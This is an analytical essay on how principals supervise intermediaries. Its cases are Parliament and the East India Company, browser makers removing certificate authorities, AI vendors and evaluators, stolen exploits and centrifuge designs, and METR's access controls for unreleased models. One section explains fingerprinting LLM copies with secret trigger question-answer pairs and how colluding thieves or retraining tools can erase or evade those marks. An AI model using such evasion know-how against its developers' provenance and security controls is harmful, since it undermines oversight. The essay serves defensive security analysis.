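According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the government lent the Company money and left it in political control rather than dismiss it, in exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority. It did this even though the prime minister, Lord North, thought so little of the directors that he told Parliament the Crown would govern the territory better. Closing the Company would have left ministers with its debts, its army and three provinces that they had no civil service to run.

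### The Acts of 1773 and 1784

The loan of £1.4 million came with a cap on dividends and a duty to send accounts to the Treasury every half-year. A second law, the Regulating Act of 1773, put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal and allowed the Crown to set up a court in Calcutta. The directors had fourteen days to pass on what they heard from India about revenue, government and the army. An earlier edition of Ilbert's *The Government of India* describes the Act's bans on presents from Indian rulers and on private trade by the highest officials. In place of private trade, Parliament gave the few people at the top salaries worth keeping, including £25,000 a year for the governor-general.

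Ministers were now much better informed, but they still could not remove anyone. In 1776 Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, authorised his agents in England to offer his resignation while hostile councillors were outvoting him. The directors accepted it and set about replacing him. Then one of his opponents died and Hastings regained control of the council. The Calcutta judges gave him an opinion that his resignation was invalid, and he stayed in office.

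A few years later, two parliamentary committees produced damning reports on the government of India, and the Commons resolved that Hastings should be recalled. The directors agreed, but the Company's shareholders could overrule them and kept him in office. The episode is good evidence for Abbott and colleagues, because more information would not have helped when Parliament already knew what it wanted but had left the decision to others.

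In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed replacing the Company's directors and shareholders with seven commissioners who could appoint and dismiss anyone in its service. His bill passed the Commons easily but failed in the Lords after the king intervened. The main objection was that it would give Fox and his friends all the Company's jobs to hand out. The Company therefore survived partly because British politicians did not trust one another with control over those jobs.

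William Pitt's Act of 1784 avoided this problem by leaving appointments with the directors and taking away most of their other freedom. A Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal appointees, could read all the Company's papers, rewrite the directors' instructions to India, and send its own if the directors delayed. Either the Crown or the directors could dismiss any official in India, and the shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved.

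The new power worked much better on individuals than on policy. The Act called conquest repugnant to the nation's wishes and forbade most wars without authority from London. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, still annexed territory vigorously and put the Company back into financial difficulty. Letters took months, so the army had often fought a war before London could react to it. The older theory of hidden action explains as much here as the theory of power does.

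The governor's dilemma also arose in a pure form in 1786, when Lord Cornwallis would accept the governor-generalship only if Parliament gave him more power. Parliament therefore let the governor-general overrule his council in special cases, which removed a check it had created thirteen years earlier.

### Taking the Company apart

Parliament renewed the Company's charter for twenty years in 1793. When the next renewal approached, British merchants wanted to enter the India trade, and the Company replied that it could not govern without its trading profits. Its accounts mixed trade with tax revenue so thoroughly that nobody could tell whether the trade made a profit. Parliament opened the India trade in 1813, left the Company its monopoly of tea and of trade with China, and ordered it to keep separate accounts for trade and revenue.

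According to The Victorian Web, an Act of 1833 removed more of the East India Company's privileges and left it governing India as trustee for the Crown, under the Board of Control. (This was a trusteeship in the legal sense, whereas Abbott and colleagues use the word for an intermediary with far more freedom.) In 1853 Parliament dropped the Company's fixed term and let it continue only until Parliament decided otherwise.

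Each of these seemingly timid steps made the eventual takeover easier. Other merchants learned the trade, the Company's finances became easier to understand, and the Board of Control spent seventy-four years handling its correspondence. When the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the state could take over without building a government from nothing.

The UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, passed in August 1858, transferred the East India Company's territories and powers to the Crown, which kept most of the Company's personnel. Lord North had said eighty-five years earlier that the Crown would do a better job. The Company had petitioned against the transfer, arguing that a council of Crown nominees would never be as independent as its directors. Parliament partly accommodated this objection by letting the directors elect seven of the fifteen members of the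 new Council of India from among themselves and former directors. It also required most of the first members to have spent at least ten years in India. The Company's London staff moved to the new department, subject to later cuts, and officials in India continued to make the appointments they had made before.

### What a certificate authority can forge

Browser makers supervise *certificate authorities*, intermediaries whose power also reaches millions of strangers, and have dismissed several within months. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The bank's site holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the bank's web address, then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the address to the public key. Browser makers keep a *root store*,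 a list of the authorities whose signatures they accept. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) notes that certificates from anyone else can trigger warnings and error pages.

Any authority on the list can normally sign a certificate for any address, whether or not the owner of that address is its customer. Someone who has a forged certificate for the bank and can redirect internet traffic, such as a government that controls the telephone network, can pose as the bank and read whatever customers type. The system is therefore about as safe as its least secure authority. If a browser accepted 60 authorities and each had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent.

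The website pays the certificate authority and mostly wants its certificate quickly and cheaply, while the user suffers if the certificate is false. Auditors have the same conflict of interest. The important difference is that the browser maker, which does not depend on the authorities' fees, decides which authorities' signatures to accept.

In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in within days but did not tell the browser makers. Somebody used the Google certificate against around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The attack came to light at the end of August only because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's keys and an Iranian user asked on a public forum why his browser was showing a warning. The main browser makers then removed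 DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within a month.

The Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar certificates for its services, resisted even this dismissal. At its request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week.

### Public logs

Most websites have no built-in protection like Google's, so engineers at Google proposed publishing every certificate that authorities issue. Under *Certificate Transparency*, an authority submits each new certificate to logs that anyone can search. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to publishing the certificate within a set period, usually a day. Chrome has required these timestamps on all new certificates since 2018. An authority can still forge a certificate for the bank, but it must either publish the forgery where the bank can find it or produce a certificate that Chrome rejects.

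The log's operator might also cheat by deleting an entry or showing different lists to different people. To prevent this, the log computes a *hash* of every entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left for the entire log. Altering any entry would change this last fingerprint, which the operator signs and outsiders can compare. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one fingerprint for each level of pairing. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the check takes a fraction of a second.

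The logs soon revealed problems at Symantec, an American security company and a much bigger authority than DigiNotar. In 2015 Google found that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's address without permission. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more suspicious Symantec certificates, which were traced to a partner firm in South Korea.

Symantec had allowed at least four outside firms to check applicants and have certificates issued in its name. Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised them properly and put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec said that only 127 were faulty. The dispute shows the limits of a log, which records what an authority issued but not how carefully anyone checked the applicant. Without trustworthy records from the partners, Google had to treat every certificate they had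 handled as suspect.

### Removal by instalments

In early 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of all valid certificates, so removing it from browsers' trusted lists overnight would have triggered warnings across much of the web. Google and Symantec agreed on a timetable instead, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

| Authority | Main complaint | Warning before Chrome's cut-off | Certificates already issued |
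|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | Hundreds of forgeries, and silence about them | None | Stopped working at once |
| Symantec (2017–2018) | Poor supervision of partners, and a record of earlier errors | About 7 months for older certificates, 13 for the rest | Stopped working in two steps |
| Entrust (2024) | Repeated rule-breaking and slow repairs | Over 4 months | Worked until they expired |
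| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Rule-breaking and broken promises to improve | 2 months | Worked until they expired |

The method used in 2024 and 2025 is the gentlest. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock after 31 July 2025. Certificates that a log had timestamped by then kept working. Suppose an authority has 398,000 customers, each with one website, whose certificates last 398 days, the maximum at the time, and expire at an even rate. Instant removal would break all their websites in one day. Under the phased method, about 1,000 websites a day would have to find another supplier, each when it needed a new certificate anyway.

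The public logs make this possible. An authority writes the issue date in the certificate itself and could backdate it to beat the deadline, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done in 2016 to get around a different rule. It cannot so easily backdate a timestamp that a log operator has signed, and Chrome requires timestamps from at least two operators.

Phasing also leaves users exposed to the old certificates, in this case until early September 2026. Google could accept that because its complaint was about sloppiness. Phasing would have been reckless with DigiNotar, where nobody had a full list of the forgeries. This exposure is getting shorter because browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

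The threat of removal has not made every authority behave. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes the latest removals as another instance of authorities failing to learn a familiar lesson. Partner firms also remain a weak point. An incident report published by Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, describes how the Japanese authority SECOM followed Chrome's approval process when it created new authorities for an outside firm to run, but not when a later certificate extended Chrome's trust to existing authorities run by outside firms. Removal has done more to get careless authorities out of the system than to make the remaining ones careful, though any errors prevented by fear of removal would not appear in the record.

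### What made dismissal credible

Google judges a certificate authority by whether its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. A website can get an equivalent certificate from another authority within minutes, often for free. Parliament could have applied Google's test to the East India Company in 1772, but it would probably still have kept the Company because the alternatives were so bad.

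But keeping more substitutes increases the browser maker's risk. By the calculation above, doubling the list from 60 authorities to 120 would raise the yearly chance of a serious failure from 45 to 70 percent. Removals also push customers towards the remaining authorities, as Symantec's went to DigiCert. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, now issues more than half of the web's certificates by most counts, and Google probably could not remove it on two months' notice. Google (2026) does plan to recruit in advance for a new kind of certificate, designed to withstand quantum computers, by inviting experienced log operators to help launch it in early 2027. Authorities will then have to qualify for a separate new list.

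When a principal can see an agent's conduct, it can act on a pattern before a disaster. DigiNotar's users learned of the problem only after the harm was done. The cases against Entrust, Chunghwa and Netlock relied on public incident reports and on promises that anyone could compare with the results. By contrast, the Company's accounts were so muddled that Parliament could not tell in 1813 which of the Company's functions the country needed.

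A planned transition reduces the harm dismissal does to the principal and everyone downstream, which raises r. Browser makers regularly practise such transitions. Chrome scheduled a routine removal of three old DigiCert roots, the master certificates from which others derive their authority, for July 2026. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* told customers that website certificates issued before the deadline would stay trusted until they expired, as with Entrust. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* gave Firefox's users a similar list of removals, with space for a replacement beside each. The possibility of reinstatement also helps. When Dickson announced Entrust's removal for Chrome, he called the decision firm but said that Entrust might regain trust if it showed real change, so Entrust still had something to gain by cooperating.

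Finally, someone on the principal's side has to understand the work. Google monitors certificate authorities with its own tools, operates logs and runs a certificate authority itself, so a bad explanation is unlikely to fool it. It also competes with the firms it removes, which is a good reason for it to publish its evidence. The British state acquired comparable knowledge through the Board of Control, and then by hiring the Company's staff.

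### AI companies and their shared vendors

AI companies buy training data, security testing and evaluations from a small set of specialist firms, and several companies often use the same one, such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability. They have shown that they can drop a supplier of training data. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplied several of its rivals. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, Google reportedly planned to do the same, and competing suppliers were eager for the business.

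A client's threat to leave is weaker when it shares the vendor with other clients. Chrome has about two thirds of the browser market, so a certificate authority that loses Chrome's trust has little left to sell, but a vendor with four equal clients loses only a quarter of its business if one leaves quietly. In the example at the start of this section, that would reduce the future business at stake from $30 million to $7.5 million and the expected loss from $17.5 million to $6.25 million. Cheating for a gain of $10 million would then be profitable even if the client that found out was certain to leave.

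The threat of dismissal becomes strong again if the vendor's other clients hear about the misconduct, but a company that discovers a lapse may keep it private because announcing it would reveal the company's own exposure and might breach the contract. Certificate authorities have to report their failures on a public tracker that every browser maker can read. Vendors to AI companies have no equivalent, and a shared register of incidents would be a fairly cheap one. The register would help less if the clients had no other vendor to switch to. One developer can replace a specialist evaluator without much trouble, but if four developers left at once, the remaining firms might not have enough staff to take them on.

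The large developers probably have the most in-house skill, since they do much of their own testing and can judge a vendor's work. A company loses that advantage in any field it hands over completely, because it can no longer tell whether the next vendor is better than the last. Keeping a few people who can repeat part of the vendor's work, and paying a second vendor to do a small share of it, would cost money every year and might look wasteful until the company needed them.

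Evaluators are a special case, because a developer's power to dismiss them is partly why they are lenient. Websites pay the certificate authorities that vouch for them, but browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Regulators and insurers could likewise let developers pay evaluators, but accept reports only from evaluators on a list they keep themselves. An evaluator would then lose more by giving a client a false favorable report than by losing that client, provided that the regulators and insurers could detect the false report and had other evaluators to turn to. The "auditor of auditors" in *Frontier AI Auditing* could keep such a list.

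A browser maker can end a certificate authority's power by dismissing it, because certificates are useless once browsers stop accepting them. But a vendor that has copied a model or test data can still use the copy after being dismissed.

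## When the intermediary can copy what it holds

An inspector can detect smuggling by counting servers, because a server that has gone to China is no longer in the warehouse. When someone copies a file and sells the copy, the owner still has the original, every check of it comes out clean, and the seller can keep working there. The thief and each buyer can also sell the same file again, whereas a smuggler needs another server for each sale.

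Copying weakens deterrence, which requires the gain from cheating to be smaller than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss discovery would cause. Discovery is less likely because copying leaves nothing missing, and the intermediary can gain more by selling copies repeatedly. Seizure helps less than it did against smuggled chips because nobody can be sure of having seized the last copy.

That condition leaves out the principal's loss. This often matters little with ordinary goods, because the owner's loss from a stolen server is usually comparable to what the thief could sell it for. With copies, the owner's loss can be much larger than the thief's gain. An exploit is valuable because few people know about the flaw it uses. Each new user makes it more likely that somebody will notice an attack and the software's maker will repair the flaw, so a thief who sells an exploit cheaply may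 destroy most of its value to the owner. A principal that bases its precautions on what a thief could earn will therefore spend too little on them.

### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, finds unknown flaws in software, writes exploits for them and sells the exploits only to the US government and select allies. Peter Williams, a former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency, became its general manager in October 2024. By then, he had been stealing from it for more than two years. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted taking eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

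The fullest account is Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor, contacted the broker, Operation Zero, and agreed a price of $240,000 for the first tool. His contracts for all eight tools promised more than $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which keeps out remote hackers but not an employee with a portable drive. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), Williams copied files in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. He also charged for support after the sale, in one case $10,000 a month.

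Trenchant learned of the theft from the FBI, not from checking its own systems. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Zero Day does not explain how the FBI knew.

Trenchant began an internal inquiry and had Williams supervise the person conducting it. Williams had "super user" rights on the secure network, so he could see all its activity and logs. The thief had not needed to break into the network, and the inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised it, apart from a former employee who had improperly gone online from an isolated device.

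In early 2025 Williams told a Trenchant developer by video call that he was suspended, and the company later fired the developer. Colleagues told the developer that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Lawfare, citing TechCrunch, notes that the company had separate teams for the two. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame.

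He also kept selling after he recognised code he had sold being used by a broker in South Korea. He delivered the last tool in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. At that meeting he described how an insider would most likely have taken the code, which was the method he had used. In August the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that neither Trenchant nor L3Harris is accused of wrongdoing.

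Williams earned more than $775,000 from Trenchant in 2024, so he had a lot of future income to lose. He presumably thought he was very unlikely to be caught, and someone who can read the logs and supervise the inquiry has good reason to think so. An inquiry into a leak should report to somebody who had no access to what leaked. That would probably have protected the developer, though it might not have caught Williams much sooner, because the FBI, which was independent of him, took about nine months from its first meeting with the company to catch him.

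The widely quoted loss of $35 million is uncertain. It started as Williams's own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but in May 2026 the court ordered $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zero Day reported. The $10 million is nearly eight times what he collected. Neither figure measures the harm to the governments that relied on the tools or to people the buyers attacked. An FBI official said in a Department of Justice announcement that this harm "cannot be undone".

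### Where the copies go

The US Treasury says that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk. Investigators can seldom trace such tools any further, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three groups using the same kit of 23 iPhone exploits within a year. In February 2025 a surveillance company's customer had it. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

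Google does not know how the Coruna kit spread but suspects a second-hand market. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Their account does not establish that Williams sold it. Coruna is also not an isolated case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another set of iPhone exploits that several surveillance vendors and suspected state hackers have used since November 2025.

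### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge drawings

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors need, and the same machines can make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed the technology through a company called Urenco. Its Dutch partner, UCN, gave some of the metallurgical research to a consultancy, FDO. In May 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe.

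Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) reports that within a week Khan was visiting UCN's plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file, according to which Khan was cleared only for "restricted" papers but worked on secret ones because of a misunderstanding. The commission that had to approve any outsider on the project did not hear about him. In late 1974 UCN asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access. He could also take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. By then he had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, in a letter written four months after India's first nuclear test.

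Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw classified drawings at Khan's house in mid-1975. De Klerk (2021) recounts in *The death of Frits Veerman* that Khan asked Veerman to photograph them before the originals went back to the plant. Veerman refused and told his superiors, who told him to keep his mouth shut. A stocktake at Almelo would have shown no drawings missing once Khan had returned them.

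FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, as Dutch officials grew worried, but he still had the blueprints he had copied. In December he took them to Pakistan, along with the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. FDO fired Veerman the same year. The whistle-blowers' authority later found that his dismissal was probably linked to his warnings, according to a Dutch government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette. Trenchant also fired a colleague of the person who had taken its material.

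A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal overturned this because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors dropped the matter, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken. Khan meanwhile supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya and probably technology to North Korea, and reportedly earned over $100 million from Libya alone. The centrifuges that reached Libya in 1997 derived from a design he had worked with more than twenty years earlier.

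The British file contains no sign that Khan was a spy from the start, though that is the usual story. *Part 1* puts much of the blame on Dutch security, which gave him material he should never have seen. Vetting people when they are hired does little to predict what they will want two years later. Agents of Iraq also stole Urenco's technology (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013).

### Forty holders

Each additional holder is another place from which a copy can leak. Suppose n holders each have a chance p of leaking in any year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one leak over t years is

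1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If forty holders each have a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak in three years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. The calculation is similar for browsers' lists of certificate authorities, but browser makers can remove a bad authority from the list, while a leaked file can't be recalled.

| Holders, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
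|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 98% |

The 1 percent is invented, and nobody has good data on the real figure. Still, the formula shows that each holder's risk must be much lower when there are many holders. To keep the three-year risk across forty holders to 10 percent, each holder's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1,100.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because many firms use the same data centre, security contractor or software. In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers linked to North Korea had compromised Axios, a widely used software package. A holder that is careful in every other way could still install a compromised package like this.

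A shared supplier can make the formula overstate or understate the risk. If each holder's entire 1 percent yearly risk came from one supplier that served all forty, they would leak together or not at all, and the three-year risk would be only about 3 percent. (For a copyable capability, forty leaks are not much worse than one.) More often the supplier's risk adds to the holders' own, and the supplier probably isn't on the principal's list of holders. If the supplier has a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach that exposes every copy, the three-year risk with forty holders rises from 70 to 74 percent. Cutting the list to ten lowers it to 37 percent, but further cuts can't bring it below 14 percent as long as any holder uses that supplier.

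### Fewer holders and divided knowledge

The simplest remedy is to give out fewer copies, but the risk depends on how many people could make another. One firm where thirty employees can access the file may be riskier than five firms with two such employees each.

Dividing the capability so that nobody holds all of it can help a lot. If it takes two people to unlock a model's weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them in a given year, the chance that both are willing is 0.01 percent. This only works if the parts are useless separately. Half of a model's weights will not run, but the components Williams stole from Trenchant had value on their own, since Trenchant sold individual components as well as complete tools.

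Someone also has to manage how access is divided, and the people whose access matters most (administrators, translators and senior managers) tend to need exceptions. Trenchant's use of separate teams apparently kept an iPhone developer away from the Chrome exploits, but it did not restrain the general manager, who had access to all the products. Khan's translation work likewise took him past limits that his clearance should have imposed.

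### Marked copies

A principal can also make each copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy identifies its holder. The holder can still leak it, but is more likely to be caught. Two holders could try to avoid being identified by combining their copies. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) describes how to trace leaks even then, with pay television as the main example.

Naor and Pinkas, in *Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe a scheme in which a broadcaster makes a table of secret keys and gives every subscriber's decoder one randomly chosen key from each row. In a small version with six rows of eight keys, the broadcaster splits the code that unlocks a programme into six pieces, one for each row, and encrypts each piece separately under each of the eight keys in its row. Any working decoder therefore needs a key from every row. Anna and Ben, for example, could build a pirate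 decoder from Anna's keys for rows 1 to 3 and Ben's for rows 4 to 6.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 | Row 6 | Matches with pirate decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate decoder | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | |
| Anna | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

However Anna and Ben mix their keys, at least one of them must have supplied three or more. An innocent subscriber has a 1 in 8 chance of matching each row, and so about a 3 percent chance of matching three or more. That is far too high for a real broadcaster, so real schemes need many more rows. For a million subscribers and up to 1,000 conspirators, one of Naor and Pinkas's schemes gives each subscriber 53,000 keys. Another gives each subscriber only 380, but the broadcaster has to send over a million encrypted keys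 along with the programme.

This kind of tracing is not guaranteed to find more than one culprit, and it does not help against a subscriber who rebroadcasts the programme itself. Naor and Pinkas thought that running a pirate station would be too expensive and risky for most people. They also mention that a dishonest broadcaster could build a fake pirate decoder to frame a customer.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI models. The owner trains each copy to give an unusual but sensible answer to certain secret questions, then identifies a suspect model by asking it those questions. Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without noticeably reducing its abilities. When they started with 8,192 pairs and then trained the model further on other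 data, more than 60 percent of the pairs survived.

If every mark were unique to one copy, three holders could avoid detection by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore gave each mark to a random 24.3 percent of the copies. Out of 2,048 marks, about 29 are then in all three conspirators' copies (0.243³ × 2,048). The copies agree on these marks, so the conspirators pass on the answers. Each conspirator's copy carries all 29, while an innocent holder's copy carries about seven of them. In the tests, this nearly always identified at least one of the three conspirators among 2,048 copies. Larger conspiracies are harder to trace. Guaranteeing success takes about twenty times as many marks against three conspirators as against two, although larger conspiracies also need more computing power to run many copies for every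 question.

All of this works only if the owner can query the suspect model, which is possible when a thief offers it to the public but not when an intelligence service uses it privately. Thieves can also attack the marks. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a tool called MEraser, which retrains a model to remove its marks and then restores its general abilities. *BlackCATT* (2026) finds that when several parties train a model together, simple marks fail against holders who pool their copies. A participant in the training might also steal an earlier version with weaker marks. Nasery and colleagues did not test a thief who both pools copies and retrains the result. A breach at a shared supplier could also give a single thief dozens of differently marked copies to compare.

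### Hardware that hides the weights

Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. A developer can send encrypted model weights to a machine with such a processor. Before releasing the key, the developer gets a signed statement from the chip showing what software is running, and withholds the key if that software could export the weights. This lets the holder use the model on its own premises without having a readable copy. If the key has to be renewed every week, the developer can also revoke access within a week.

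The weakness of protected hardware is that the holder has the chip and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. Pay television had this problem with smart cards. Naor and Pinkas warned that such devices were not always as secure as supposed, because researchers had extracted hidden keys by causing faults in the hardware. They expected protected hardware to make attacks more expensive, which is reasonable to expect for AI too. But a government that wanted a leading model could justify spending far more on an attack than a television pirate could, and it would need to succeed only once. The hardware also doesn't stop a holder from misusing the model without copying it.

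### Capabilities that expire

A stolen copy does less damage if it soon stops being useful. Exploits become less useful over time, to some extent, because software makers repair the flaws they rely on. Williams's buyer therefore paid for updates, and stopped getting them when the FBI caught Williams.

Coruna suggests that exploits can stay useful long after they are patched. Apple fixed the newest iPhone browser flaw used by the kit in January 2024, but all the uses that Google described came more than a year later, against people who had not updated their phones. Google says the groups that obtained the kit also learned techniques they can reuse with new flaws. Centrifuge designs stay useful even longer. An AI model probably falls somewhere in between, because its commercial value drops when a better one appears, but it remains just as capable of helping with a cyberattack.

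Principals can limit how long some copied material stays useful, for instance by changing passwords or writing new test questions after each evaluation, but they can't do this for a weapon design or for model weights that have already leaked.

### Use without possession

A principal avoids many of these problems if the intermediary never gets a copy. Hosted access to an AI model works this way, although customers can still copy part of the model's ability by distillation. UCN could have done something similar by making Khan translate in a supervised room at Almelo and leave his notes there.

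Even with hosting, the original has to be stored somewhere, and the owner's staff can reach it. Williams, for example, was an insider at the firm that made the tools. Hosting replaces forty outside holders with one owner, which is an improvement only if that owner is not much more careless than the forty combined.

### Files and skills

A contract can require a departing contractor to return or delete files, and a court can sometimes enforce this, but neither can erase what the contractor remembers. Khan took blueprints to Pakistan, along with knowledge of how centrifuges worked and which companies sold the parts. Zero Day infers from the court documents that Williams may have written some of the code he stole. If he did, he could perhaps have rewritten that code from memory.

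A thief who copies files often still needs skilled people to explain them. After Khan left, he kept writing to Urenco's staff and contractors for more technical information, which suggests that the blueprints left gaps. A principal may therefore do better to stay on good terms with experienced people than to try to track down every document.

Principals also benefit from skills people learned elsewhere. An evaluator is worth hiring because it has tested other companies' models, and it will take what it learns to the next client. A contract can forbid the evaluator to disclose a particular weakness, and the developer can often repair that weakness, which makes the knowledge harmless. Trying to prevent all learning would leave the principal with inexperienced contractors.

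### Why share copies at all

An evaluator with only hosted access has to trust the developer to serve the same model that customers get, to leave it unchanged between tests, and to keep the account open after a bad result. With its own copy, the evaluator can examine the model's internals, repeat a test a year later, and probe for weaknesses without the developer watching. A second evaluator can also check the work on the same model.

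Copies also protect against loss. A hospital that relies on a hosted model loses it if the owner goes bankrupt, suffers an attack or cuts off access in a dispute. Suppose each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable over three years. Keeping three copies instead of one then reduces the chance of losing the model altogether from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. But with the 1 percent yearly leak rate from the table, three holders have about a 9 percent chance of at least one leak in that time.

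Going from three copies to forty would barely reduce the risk of loss, but would raise the risk of a leak from 9 percent to 70 percent. Similarly, a second independent evaluator improves checking far more than the fortieth would. Both arguments support giving copies to a few well-chosen holders. They support wide distribution only if the principal could tolerate the worst thing a stranger might do with a copy. Developers who publish their weights must believe, at least implicitly, that they could.

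## Limiting what contractors and evaluators can reach

Most contractors and evaluators can do their work through hosted access, without holding a copy of the capability. But people can still share an account, steal it, use it on the wrong target or keep using it after the job ends.

Suppose there is a chance p that somebody misuses an account, that misuse does d dollars of damage an hour, and that the principal takes T hours to stop it. The expected loss is

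p × d × T

If p is 2 percent, d is $10,000 an hour and T is 100 hours, the expected loss is $20,000. Halving all three cuts it to $2,500. Choosing and identifying users lowers p, limiting what the account can reach lowers d, and expiry dates, logs and prompt removal of access shorten T. The formula assumes that damage accrues at a steady rate. With stolen data, an intruder may copy everything within reach in the first hour, and then only a small d limits the loss.

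### From the background check to the last login

METR has published a summary, accurate as of February 2026, of how it protects the unreleased models and confidential information that developers give it. Most of these measures operate inside METR, where a developer cannot easily monitor them.

*Vetting* comes first. METR runs background and reference checks when it hires, then trains each person individually, with mock questioning to practise keeping secrets. The checks keep out people with worrying records, but they delay the start of work, and Khan's case showed how little they predict about later conduct.

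*Named users* each have their own account. METR's staff log in with FIDO2, a standard in which a device proves that it holds a secret key, so there is no password for a fake website to capture. Most services also accept only preapproved devices. These measures make it harder for outsiders to use a stolen login, and individual accounts tie each action to a person. The arrangement is inconvenient because staff can't lend each other accounts and a lost device can stop a day's work.

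*Narrow scope* limits what each account can do. At METR, only the researchers on a particular evaluation can send requests to the model or read its answers, and a gateway checks permission on every request. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both speakers know which model it is. A drawback of limiting access is that the colleague most likely to notice a mistake may not be allowed to see the results.

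Secrets also leak in ways that no gateway can stop. METR warns its staff about meeting titles on room displays, poor soundproofing and bets on prediction markets. If employees truthfully say they have not seen some models but decline to comment on others, they reveal which ones they have seen.

*Expiry* closes an account on a set date, even if everyone forgets it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites other industries that give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically. METR's summary does not mention end dates. Expiry can interrupt long jobs. Anthropic describes single test runs of up to 34 hours, which would outlast a key that expired every day unless it was renewed.

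*Separation* stops a break-in from spreading. METR keeps its connections to models inside a private network, allows only approved programs on its computers, and makes a separate, restricted copy of its testing code for each evaluation. Maintaining the copies takes work, and cutting off the internet makes hacking tests less realistic.

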